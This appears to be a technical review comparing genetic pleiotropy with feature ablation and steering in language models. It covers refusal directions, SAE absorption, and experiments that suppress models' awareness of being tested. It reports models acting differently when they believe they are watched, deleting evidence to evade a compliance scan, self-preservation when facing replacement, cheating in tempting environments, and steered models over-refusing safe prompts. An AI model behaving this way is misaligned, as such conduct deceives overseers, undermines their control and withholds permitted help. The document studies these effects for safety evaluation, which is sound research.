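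*Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy*, a simulation of metabolism in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, estimates how much each source contributes. The *E. coli* gene *purB* encodes an enzyme that catalyzes two reactions. Disabling the gene reduced the production of 18 substances that the cell needs for growth. Blocking only one reaction affected 16 substances, and blocking only the other affected 10. Most of the gene's pleiotropy therefore comes from each reaction's wide effects, and only a little comes from the enzyme catalyzing two reactions.

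A single feature in a language model could affect more than one behavior. Suppose that suppressing feature F stops refusals and also makes the model's replies less formal. F might act on refusal and formality separately, or through a later feature G that affects both. To find out, an experimenter can keep F suppressed and restore G to its original value. If refusals and formality both return, F's effects on them pass through G.

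Pleiotropic effects result from losing the intended gene, whereas off-target effects do not. Independent reagents for one gene should therefore share all of its pleiotropic effects, but they are unlikely to share an off-target one. In a null background, where the gene is already missing, a reagent should produce only its off-target effects.

### The cost of steering refusal

To make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped one SAE feature to a high value. The model refused more, but its general performance fell:

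| Measure | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The team found no refusals in the last three tests, so those scores fell because the model gave wrong answers. On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, the model became much more likely to pick option C than any other.

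One explanation for the lower scores is pleiotropy, meaning that the model also needs the refusal feature for mathematics. However, strengthening a feature for Western philosophy lowered the scores too, sometimes by more. One steered answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the losses come from feature steering in general, not from steering refusal in particular. If so, the losses are more like the general toxicity of a reagent than pleiotropy. The philosophy feature is an imperfect control, though, because the team found it among the features active during a refusal.

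Strengthening a feature also can't show that the model normally needs it for mathematics. An experimenter would have to show that the feature is active on mathematics problems and that removing it lowers the model's score on them.

A second direction that also controls refusal can serve as a second reagent. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions while penalizing changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Ablating the standard direction, which is a difference between average activations, lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the trained directions did 40% less damage on average and were about as good at stopping refusals. Part of the damage from ablating the standard direction therefore did not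 come from the loss of refusal. The damage common to both directions could be pleiotropic, or both ablations might disturb the same unrelated feature.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects before steering. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added one unit of the feature's direction to the stream and counted how many features at a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the change in the model's output. Properties such as how tightly other features' directions crowd around a feature predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature was active.

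The best predictor varied between models, though. It was crowding in GPT-2 small and the feature's direct effect on the output scores in Pythia-70M. Choosing features with low predicted side effects reduced actual side effects on new text in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the benefit in Pythia-70M was not statistically clear. The count also includes later features that change as part of the steered feature's normal function, so it can't separate pleiotropy from off-target effects.

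Other ways of changing a model have side effects too. *CorrSteer* (2025) reports that its method of steering with SAE features caused fewer unintended losses than fine-tuning did at comparable accuracy.

### Specificity and double dissociation

A specificity test checks whether an edit changes the target behavior without changing others. The most useful comparison is a behavior that looks like the target but should have a different cause. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, one such behavior is agreeing with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy also reduced factual agreement by 20%. The steering direction may represent disagreement in general, or it may overlap with the refusal direction, a possibility the paper leaves for later work.

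An unchanged score is reassuring only if the test could have detected damage. Random ablations by Luo and colleagues showed that MMLU can miss damage that a mathematics test detects.

*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a more thorough specificity test. Steering a 32-billion-parameter model along a pain direction made it choose harmful options over harmless ones. Steering barely changed its accuracy on 100 factual questions (138 of 200 answers were correct with steering and 137 of 200 without). A fear direction of the same size led to harmful choices in 3 to 16% of trials, no more often than random directions did (8 to 19%). But a second apparent effect was not specific to the pain direction. The model was more likely to press a relief button again when the button was a sham than when it was real, by 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with a random direction. An edit's effect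 on one behavior can therefore be specific even if its effect on another is not.

An edit may stop the target behavior and spare others only because the target is easier to disrupt. Suppose refusal stops once general damage to the model exceeds 1, and arithmetic fails once it exceeds 3. An edit with a damage of 2 will stop refusals and leave arithmetic intact, even if it has no special connection with refusal. If another edit impairs arithmetic but spares refusal, a single scale of damage can't explain both results, because any damage high enough to impair arithmetic would also stop refusals.

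Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation, a term that Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. A well-known example comes from two patients with brain damage. Henry Molaison could repeat a short string of digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a man who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning.

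A double dissociation shows that two kinds of damage have different effects, but it doesn't show that each behavior has its own dedicated part. David Plaut argued this in 1995 using a neural network trained to read words. Damage in one place impaired abstract words more, and severe damage in another place impaired concrete words more. Both places were involved in reading both kinds of word, so neither was dedicated to one kind.

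Two distinct features may also fail to show a double dissociation if one feeds into the other. For instance, models seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Ablating one direction would directly remove only about 2.6% (0.16²) of the readout along the other.

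In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that steering along a refusal direction tended to make models refuse harmless requests without judging them harmful, while steering along a harm direction could change the judgment itself. We would expect these results if the harm representation feeds into refusal, because editing it could then change both the judgment and the resulting refusal, while editing the refusal feature would change only the refusal.

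### How a dictionary divides a concept

When several features share a behavior, the cause may be the sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than the model. A larger SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, as when a mathematics feature might become separate algebra and geometry features. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with capital "L". Suppressing either one would remove only part of the concept "starts with L".

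Splitting is fairly easy to notice because the narrow features have recognizable meanings. Chanin and colleagues also identified a less visible problem, feature absorption, in which a broad feature fails to activate on some examples it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead.

Absorption arises because SAE training penalizes feature activity to keep it sparse. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a unit direction p and the word "short" by a perpendicular unit direction q. For most words starting with S, the relevant part of the stream is p, but for "short" it is p + q. An SAE with one feature for p and one for q needs both to reproduce "short", with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. If the second feature instead has the direction (p + q)/√2, it can reproduce "short" alone with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The first feature stays inactive on "short" if its encoder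 weights are p − q, since (p − q)·(p + q) = 1 − 1 = 0. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favors this solution.

At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responded to most tokens starting with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a separately trained "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along that direction.

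When the team asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption can make suppression misleading in two ways. Suppressing the "starts with S" feature would impair answers about most S words but not about "short", as if a backup component had taken over for that word. Suppressing the "short" feature would remove both the word's identity and its first letter, which could look like pleiotropy. Both results would come from how the SAE divides the stream into features.

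### The role of the training seed

This division also depends partly on chance. SAE training starts from random numbers set by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. They counted two features as shared if each was the other's best match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. Some of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single SAE probably misses features that another would find.

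Suppressing a feature that two SAEs share may still give different results, because the feature's direction can differ between them. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.7, ablating one removes only 49% of the readout along the other. A researcher who finds a refusal feature in one SAE should therefore repeat the experiment with its nearest match in an SAE trained with another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to be less pessimistic about whether features recur across SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, though they compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

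Removing a set of unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. As a group, the unstable features from one SAE covered much the same region of the model's activity as those from another. Different seeds may therefore divide the same region in different ways, which is a reason to suppress the whole region. But the region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the space available, so suppressing all of it would be a very broad edit.

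### When one ablation changes little

A chat model's voice seems to depend on many features. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features that distinguish Gemma 3 4B's default assistant from characters it plays or writes about. In a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior they had tied to it. They suggest that the SAE may have split the representation over several features, or that the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Ding and colleagues made a similar judgment about refusal. When they adapted an earlier steering method, they avoided its single-feature version because they considered one feature too small for a signal spread across layers.

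Danilov and colleagues regard these failed ablations as false negatives and rely instead on steering the feature by plus or minus twice its peak activity. But if the model didn't normally use the feature, ablation would also fail, and steering could still succeed. This risk is visible in their own control, where between 40% and 72% of random directions at three layers changed the model's text consistently enough to pass their test for an effect, although none brought out the assistant's identity or habits.

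Ablating all the features tied to a behavior together, at every token that carries the relevant information, could help show whether the model uses them. If the behavior stopped, and ablating an equally active random set of features didn't stop it, the failed single ablations would be false negatives. If the behavior continued, the steering results would be weak evidence that the model uses any of these features.

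### Several refusal directions

Refusal seemed to be the best example of one direction for one behavior, but later work has complicated this. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole families of refusal directions. They trained several perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero,

would also control refusal. Such a set forms a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew.

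Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test of independence, in which ablating either direction must leave the activity's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions came close to passing. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the standard refusal direction. The researchers concluded that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

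The results don't establish that conclusion, because a single mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose the relevant part of the stream is x = (2, 2), and the model refuses whenever the sum of the coordinates exceeds 3. The sum is 4, so the model refuses. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 2 and stops the refusal. The two directions are perpendicular, ablating one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, and ablating both has a larger effect than ablating one. Yet the model decides whether to refuse from a single quantity, the sum.

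*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares kinds of refusal using 11 directions, computed from sets of prompts that included harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction raised refusals from 50% to at least 92% on prompts the model should refuse and to at least 93% on harmless ones. The direction for incomplete questions was weaker in the other two models, raising refusals only to 65–70% in Llama and leaving them at about 50% in Qwen.

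The paper describes refusal steering as a single control knob, but any two effective directions will look alike once the model refuses almost every request, so these figures can't show smaller differences between them. The wording of the refusals did differ. For example, steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while several safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

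Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. A double dissociation would also require an edit that stops the other refusals and leaves the safety refusals in place.

However, ablating the general safety direction ended only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma on a common pool of harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with other results, where ablating the same direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets ended 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% of refusals, respectively.

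The overlap between directions may partly explain why the mixture did so well. If 11 unit vectors all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, their average has a squared cosine with each of them of

(1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11 = 0.545.

Ablating the average of the 11 directions would remove about 55% of the readout along each of them, while ablating any single direction would remove only 25% of the readout along each of the others.

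Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set might contain a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, a request for the phone number of a real private individual, and a version of each that the model can properly answer. They then computed a direction for each kind of refusal in the usual way, as a difference between averages.

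In six models, the knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. They differed most in the last few layers, where the knowledge direction favored words about uncertainty and availability, and the safety direction favored words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies its reason.

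They also trained classifiers to recognize each kind of refusal from the model's activity. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as evidence that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal. But a classifier also learns a threshold, so it could transfer poorly because the same signal is typically stronger in one kind of refusal than in the other.

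Most of this evidence concerns what researchers can read from the model's activity. Adding the directions to the residual stream also generally increased refusals of answerable prompts, strongly in Llama but less in Gemma. Suppression would test more directly whether the model depends on what the safety and knowledge refusal directions share. Because their cosines are 0.70 to 0.79, ablating the direction halfway between them would remove 85 to 90% of the readout along each. If both kinds of refusal stopped, they would depend on something in that shared direction, and if only safety refusals stopped, the model would have another way to produce knowledge refusals.

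### The omnigenic model

Geneticists have proposed an extreme version of the idea that many parts contribute to one trait. Studies of large populations have linked height and many common diseases to variants scattered across most of the genome. In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard offered an explanation, the omnigenic model. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, but genes regulate one another through dense networks, so nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue also has a small indirect effect. These peripheral genes are so numerous that together they account for most of the inherited variation.

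*HOPS*, a study of pleiotropy in human genetic variation, largely supports the idea that such networks spread small effects widely. It found that pleiotropy was common and that many of the genes involved have general roles, such as passing signals within cells.

In 2018, Naomi Wray and colleagues questioned the distinction between core and peripheral genes. They agreed that very many genes influence common diseases, but they doubted that each disease has a small set of core genes and advised against designing experiments to find one. Researchers also disagree about how far pleiotropy extends. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* explains that a mutation that affects more traits is more likely to harm at least one of them, so widespread pleiotropy should make it harder for organisms to evolve.

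If language models resemble the omnigenic picture, suppressing almost any active feature will change the refusal score slightly. An experimenter with enough prompts could then find thousands of features with statistically significant effects on refusal. Comparing the size of an effect with the effects of equally active features would be more informative than testing whether it differs from zero. Wray's objection would also apply, because there may be no sharp boundary between "refusal features" and the rest.

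The comparison is limited, however, because the omnigenic model describes mild variants that people naturally carry, whereas an ablation removes a feature completely. Blocking a gene's product can have a large effect even if the gene explains little natural variation. Statins, for example, block the human counterpart of the enzyme that yeast makes from *HMG1* and *HMG2*. Common variants near the human gene change LDL cholesterol by only a few percent, but statins often lower it by a third or more.

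### A handle on a distributed computation

A single direction can be a real and useful means of controlling a behavior even if the computation behind that behavior is spread over many components. The statin example supports this reply to researchers who doubt simple accounts of refusal. Suppose that 100 components each write 0.03 along a direction d, and that the model refuses when the total exceeds 1. Removing any one component only lowers the total from 3 to 2.97, and the model still refuses after losing 66 of them. But ablating d sets the total to zero and stops the refusal.

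O'Brien and colleagues take this practical view. They count a feature as mediating a behavior if editing it reliably changes the behavior, and they leave open whether the feature has other roles or the behavior has other causes. The mixed refusal direction fits this view because it controlled most refusals, even though different kinds of request produced different patterns of activity.

This reply supports the claim that suppression controls the tested behavior, within the limits that specificity tests reveal. It doesn't establish that the suppressed feature or direction is the only route to the behavior. Even suppressing the mixed direction left 13% to 31% of refusals in place, depending on the model. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports several settings in which a suppressed behavior could often be restored while the targeted features stayed suppressed.

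## What has suppression shown about models that recognize a test?

AI developers use suppression to help judge whether a new model is safe. A model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may behave better in a test than in real use. To estimate the effect of this awareness, developers suppress the internal signals that seem to represent it and check whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the ordinary test may have made the model look safer than it is.

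This reasoning has a hidden premise:

behavior in a test with awareness suppressed = behavior in a real situation with no edit.

Suppose a model never takes a harmful action in tests but would do so in 2% of comparable real situations. An edit meant to suppress its awareness of being tested might raise the rate in tests to 8% if it also impairs the model's judgment, or only to 0.5% if it leaves most of the awareness in place. The developer knows the test rates before and after the edit but not the 2%, so can't tell whether the edit went too far or not far enough. Real situations also differ from tests in ways unrelated to whether the model recognizes a test.

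### A model whose deployment behavior is known

In 2025, Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda tested the premise by building a model whose behavior in tests and in ordinary use they knew. They trained Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open model, on documents about itself. According to these documents, the model adds type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to Python code during tests but not in ordinary use, and a particular cue in the prompt always means a test. Further training strengthened the model's tendency to use type hints in tests.

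The team then steered the model away from a direction associated with being tested. The model wrote code as it did in deployment, even with the cue present. The team had computed the direction in the original model, before the extra training that taught the link between tests and type hints, so the direction could not simply encode that link.

The premise can therefore hold, at least for a harmless habit that follows an explicit rule. In a commercial model, awareness may affect behavior in many ways that nobody designed. The developer also has no known deployment behavior for comparison, so can't check which steering strength reproduces it.

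### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published at its release, describes suppression experiments with 14 directions. Four were SAE features, for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", that had become more active on misconduct tests during training. Researchers picked another six SAE features less systematically, for example by looking for activity when the model wrote that it was in a test. They computed the last four directions from pairs of prompts, one describing a fictional or test situation and the other a real one, using the same kind of subtraction that produced the refusal direction.

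The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly garbling the text. Most of the experiments used scenarios that give the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself:

| Test | Unedited model mentions a test | Harmful actions, unedited | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed |
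|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations ("honeypots") | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Opportunities involving financial crime | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them led to harmful actions, mostly in 1 to 5% of scenarios. In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been giving students the company's private techniques. A compliance scan was coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record. The unedited model refused to delete them. When the researchers suppressed the direction that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

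As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random SAE features, using vectors as long as those for the chosen features. The random vectors reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen ones did and caused no harmful actions, so steering with a vector of that length is not enough by itself to cause such actions. The control is weaker for the four directions from paired prompts because the random vectors did not match their lengths. Anthropic multiplied these four by a common factor, which did not make them equally long.

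The chosen directions might also combine test awareness with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features' typical examples don't suggest an ethical concept. This evidence makes an obvious mixture less likely, but overlapping directions can still have effects that their labels don't describe.

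The edit may also have impaired the model's judgment. The edited model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, while unedited models that misbehave in such scenarios usually discuss it first. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every action the scenario offered, or weakened its reasoning. Researchers could test the first suggestion by adding pointless but harmless actions to the scenarios. If the edited model also took those more often than the unedited model, its misconduct would be poor evidence of how it behaves when it believes a situation is real.

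### The signal or the sentence?

Anthropic repeated the experiment in automated audits, in which another model sets up long scenarios and a grader scores the tested model's behavior. Suppressing several of the directions raised the misconduct scores, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. The edited model went along with harmful instructions or leading situations more often, but it did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

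Runs with fewer mentions of a test tended to have more misconduct. Anthropic gives two explanations. An internal signal may cause the model both to mention the test and to behave well, or writing "this is a test" may itself restrain the model. The unedited answer in the file-deletion example never mentioned a test. This favors the first explanation, but it comes from a single transcript.

An experimenter could distinguish the two by inserting the missing sentence into an edited run. If misconduct then disappeared, the sentence would be enough to prevent it even with the internal signal suppressed. The experimenter could also delete the sentence from an unedited run and let the model continue, to test whether the signal alone is enough.

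### Did the unedited model depend on these features?

To see whether the features matter when they aren't edited, Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model misbehaved. Their activity on the prompt alone was an even worse predictor.

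This is weak evidence that the unedited model depends on the features. However, the honeypots are all artificial, so the features may have been highly active on nearly all of them. The features could then have a large effect on how behavior differs between tests and real use while explaining little of the variation among tests.

Anthropic also infers that growth in the "fake or suspicious content" feature during training probably contributed to the model's improved scores. A more direct test would set the feature in the final model to the values it had in the earlier version, instead of steering as strongly as possible without degrading the text.

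The earlier version was more sensitive to suppression than the final one. Suppressing some directions raised its rate of harmful actions on the honeypots above the previous model's rate (about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4). The final version stayed below that rate under every edit. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training had also improved it in other ways. It added that this dependence need not involve strategic deception, because recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

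The comparison with Sonnet 4 is cautious in one respect, because it suppresses test awareness in the new model and leaves any such awareness in Sonnet 4 intact. But ranking the two models in artificial scenarios doesn't show how often either would misbehave in real ones.

### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used four directions, all from paired prompts. Two used a set of prompts from Hua and colleagues, and the other two contrasted testing with conversation and fiction with reality. The random controls came from ordinary sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These controls matched the four directions more closely than random SAE features would, because they were made and scaled in the same way.

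The researchers set the steering strength to a tenth of the typical length of the residual stream vector in the middle of the model, which was roughly the highest strength that didn't produce strange output. They took a vector for each layer, and the changes made at successive layers can add up.

In the audits, misconduct clearly increased only when the suppressed direction was the one contrasting testing with conversation. The rate was then higher than for the unedited Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than for Sonnet 4.5. It rose mainly because the model cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, harmful actions stayed near zero under every edit. Suppression also made no significant difference on two tests of biology knowledge, so Anthropic found no sign that the model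 was hiding its ability on them.

The controls make it unlikely that steering of the same strength in an arbitrary direction would have had the same effect in the audits. But steering away from "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and toward "having a conversation with a user" may make a model more accommodating to users, whether or not it suspects a test. This would fit both the kind of misconduct that increased and the much smaller effects of the other three directions. A useful control would be a direction that contrasts conversation with another activity, such as processing a document, without mentioning tests.

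Anthropic offers two explanations for the result. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in real settings than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the same check would run during a real attempt. The edit would then remove a safeguard that still works in deployment, making the edited model behave worse than the deployed one. Recording the suppressed signal during real misuse attempts would help decide between the two explanations.

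The results near zero are also hard to interpret because suppression was incomplete. Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a model that describes another model's internal activity, to look for awareness that the tested model did not mention. On the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and greatly reduced unspoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The measure may exaggerate how much remained, since a transcript counted as aware if the oracle reported awareness on just one of 50 sampled tokens. If the oracle were wrong on 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts with no awareness. So the steered model may have avoided blackmail because it behaves well even when it doesn't recognize a test, or because it still recognized this one.

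Anthropic suppressed three new directions in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview: one each for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. An automated process generated the paired prompts, and the controls again came from ordinary sentence pairs. Suppressing each direction moderately increased misconduct in the audits, though the model still scored better than the unedited Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

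Similar results from three directions are less likely to be an accident of one pair of sentences, which is the same reason geneticists use several reagents. But the third direction comes from prompts about an agent's conduct, not just its beliefs, so the worry that a direction mixes several concepts applies more to it than to the Sonnet 4.5 prompts, which didn't mention conduct. Suppressing awareness in Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, raised deception more than it had in earlier models, so we can't assume that other models will change as little as Mythos Preview did.

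Researchers could also run a null-background test on Mythos Preview. In audits that didn't mention testing, Anthropic found clear signs of awareness, spoken or not, in 7.6% of the model's turns and no signs in 83%. Researchers could apply the same push to both groups of turns and compare the effects. If it increased misconduct just as much where the model had shown no awareness, removing awareness could not explain the increase.

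### Suppressing awareness and raising it

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) steered models in both directions. They asked each model whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored better on average. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when it was in that role but recommended switching when it was the replacement.

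Using the method of Hua and colleagues, the team steered two models:

| Model | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

If awareness of the test had been hiding self-preservation, suppressing that awareness should have raised the rate of self-preservation. The rate did not rise in either model, and Migliarini and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of models distorting their results by behaving strategically. But there may have been little awareness to suppress. Only 0.8% of Nemotron's outputs contained phrases suggesting that it recognized a test, and steering lowered this to 0.7%. If awareness was present only in those outputs, removing it could hardly have changed the overall rate, even if awareness strongly affects behavior when it occurs.

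The opposite edit raised the frequency of such phrases to 5.2% and lowered the self-preservation rate by 16.8 points. This suggests that Nemotron would behave differently if it suspected a test more often, but the published comparison doesn't include a random direction as a control. General damage to the model could also lower the self-preservation rate, because a model that answered both questions at random would score 25%. If the edit made the model answer at random in about 53% of the scenarios and didn't affect the others, the rate would fall from 56.7% to 39.9%.

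The benchmark already contains a check for random answers, which would often produce the opposite inconsistency. A model would recommend its own replacement when it is the current system but argue against itself when it is the proposed one. Most of the models with a reported breakdown did this in about 1% of scenarios or fewer. If 53% of answers were random, the rate would be at least 13%. If the rate stayed near 1% in the steered model, random answering could not explain the drop.

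Qwen's rate fell under both edits, which can't be a simple effect of more or less awareness. Its unedited rate also had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so neither fall is reliable evidence of an effect.

### Evidence from the newest models

Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behavior. More recently, the company has relied on tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses these tools instead of suppression experiments in its discussion of reliability.

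An investigating model used the translations to examine transcripts from tests and monitoring. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had flagged most of them. In some, the translations suggested that the model regarded the situation as a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the model seemed to regard the situation as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. Because of how the transcripts were selected, these cases can't show how common either pattern is.

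An average can hide the effects of suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppose this awareness prevents misconduct in five scenarios out of 100 and encourages it in five others, because the model thinks nothing in the test is real. Suppressing the awareness would then cause five harmful actions and prevent five. A developer who looked only at the total would see no change and conclude that awareness doesn't matter. Comparing each scenario with and without suppression would reveal both effects.

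For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or more means that the translated activity links awareness to a particular choice. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The objection is fair as far as the scores go, because a judge can find that awareness accompanied a choice without knowing what the model would have chosen otherwise. Only an intervention can show that.

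Researchers can also intervene by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

Changing the prompt avoids putting the model in an unnatural internal state. But the added line makes the test more obvious, while developers want to know how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The line also tells the model what the test measures, which could itself discourage cheating. The result comes from a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Still, the large difference between two closely related models is a reason not to assume that conclusions about awareness in one release apply to the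 next.

### Why developers use suppression anyway

The simplest alternative to suppression is to read what a model writes about being tested, but this misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. Most of the awareness that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview was unstated. Building tests that a model can't distinguish from real use would solve the problem more directly but is difficult, whereas developers can apply suppression to the tests they already have.

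In the Sonnet 4.5 report, Anthropic argues that examining a model's internal activity can reveal gaps between its behavior in tests and in deployment, and recommends making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. It does not present suppression as a substitute for realistic tests. It says developers also need to see the model act normally in realistic, high-stakes scenarios, and that even a perfect understanding of its behavior in contrived ones would not be enough. It also asks for more systematic ways to choose steering strength and detect damage.

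Suppression is most useful here as a stress test. If misconduct rises sharply, the developer has reason to investigate and to build more realistic versions of the scenarios where it occurred, but the increase doesn't estimate how often the model will misbehave after release. A result near zero is reassuring only if the edit removed the model's awareness of being tested, and Opus 4.6 shows that not mentioning the test doesn't prove a model is unaware of it.

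### Deception features and claims of experience

Researchers have also used suppression in a case where no one can check the model's answer. In 2025, Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt prompted Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing and then asked it about subjective experience. The model claimed to have experience in 96% of trials when they suppressed SAE features related to deception and role-play, and in 16% when they strengthened those features.

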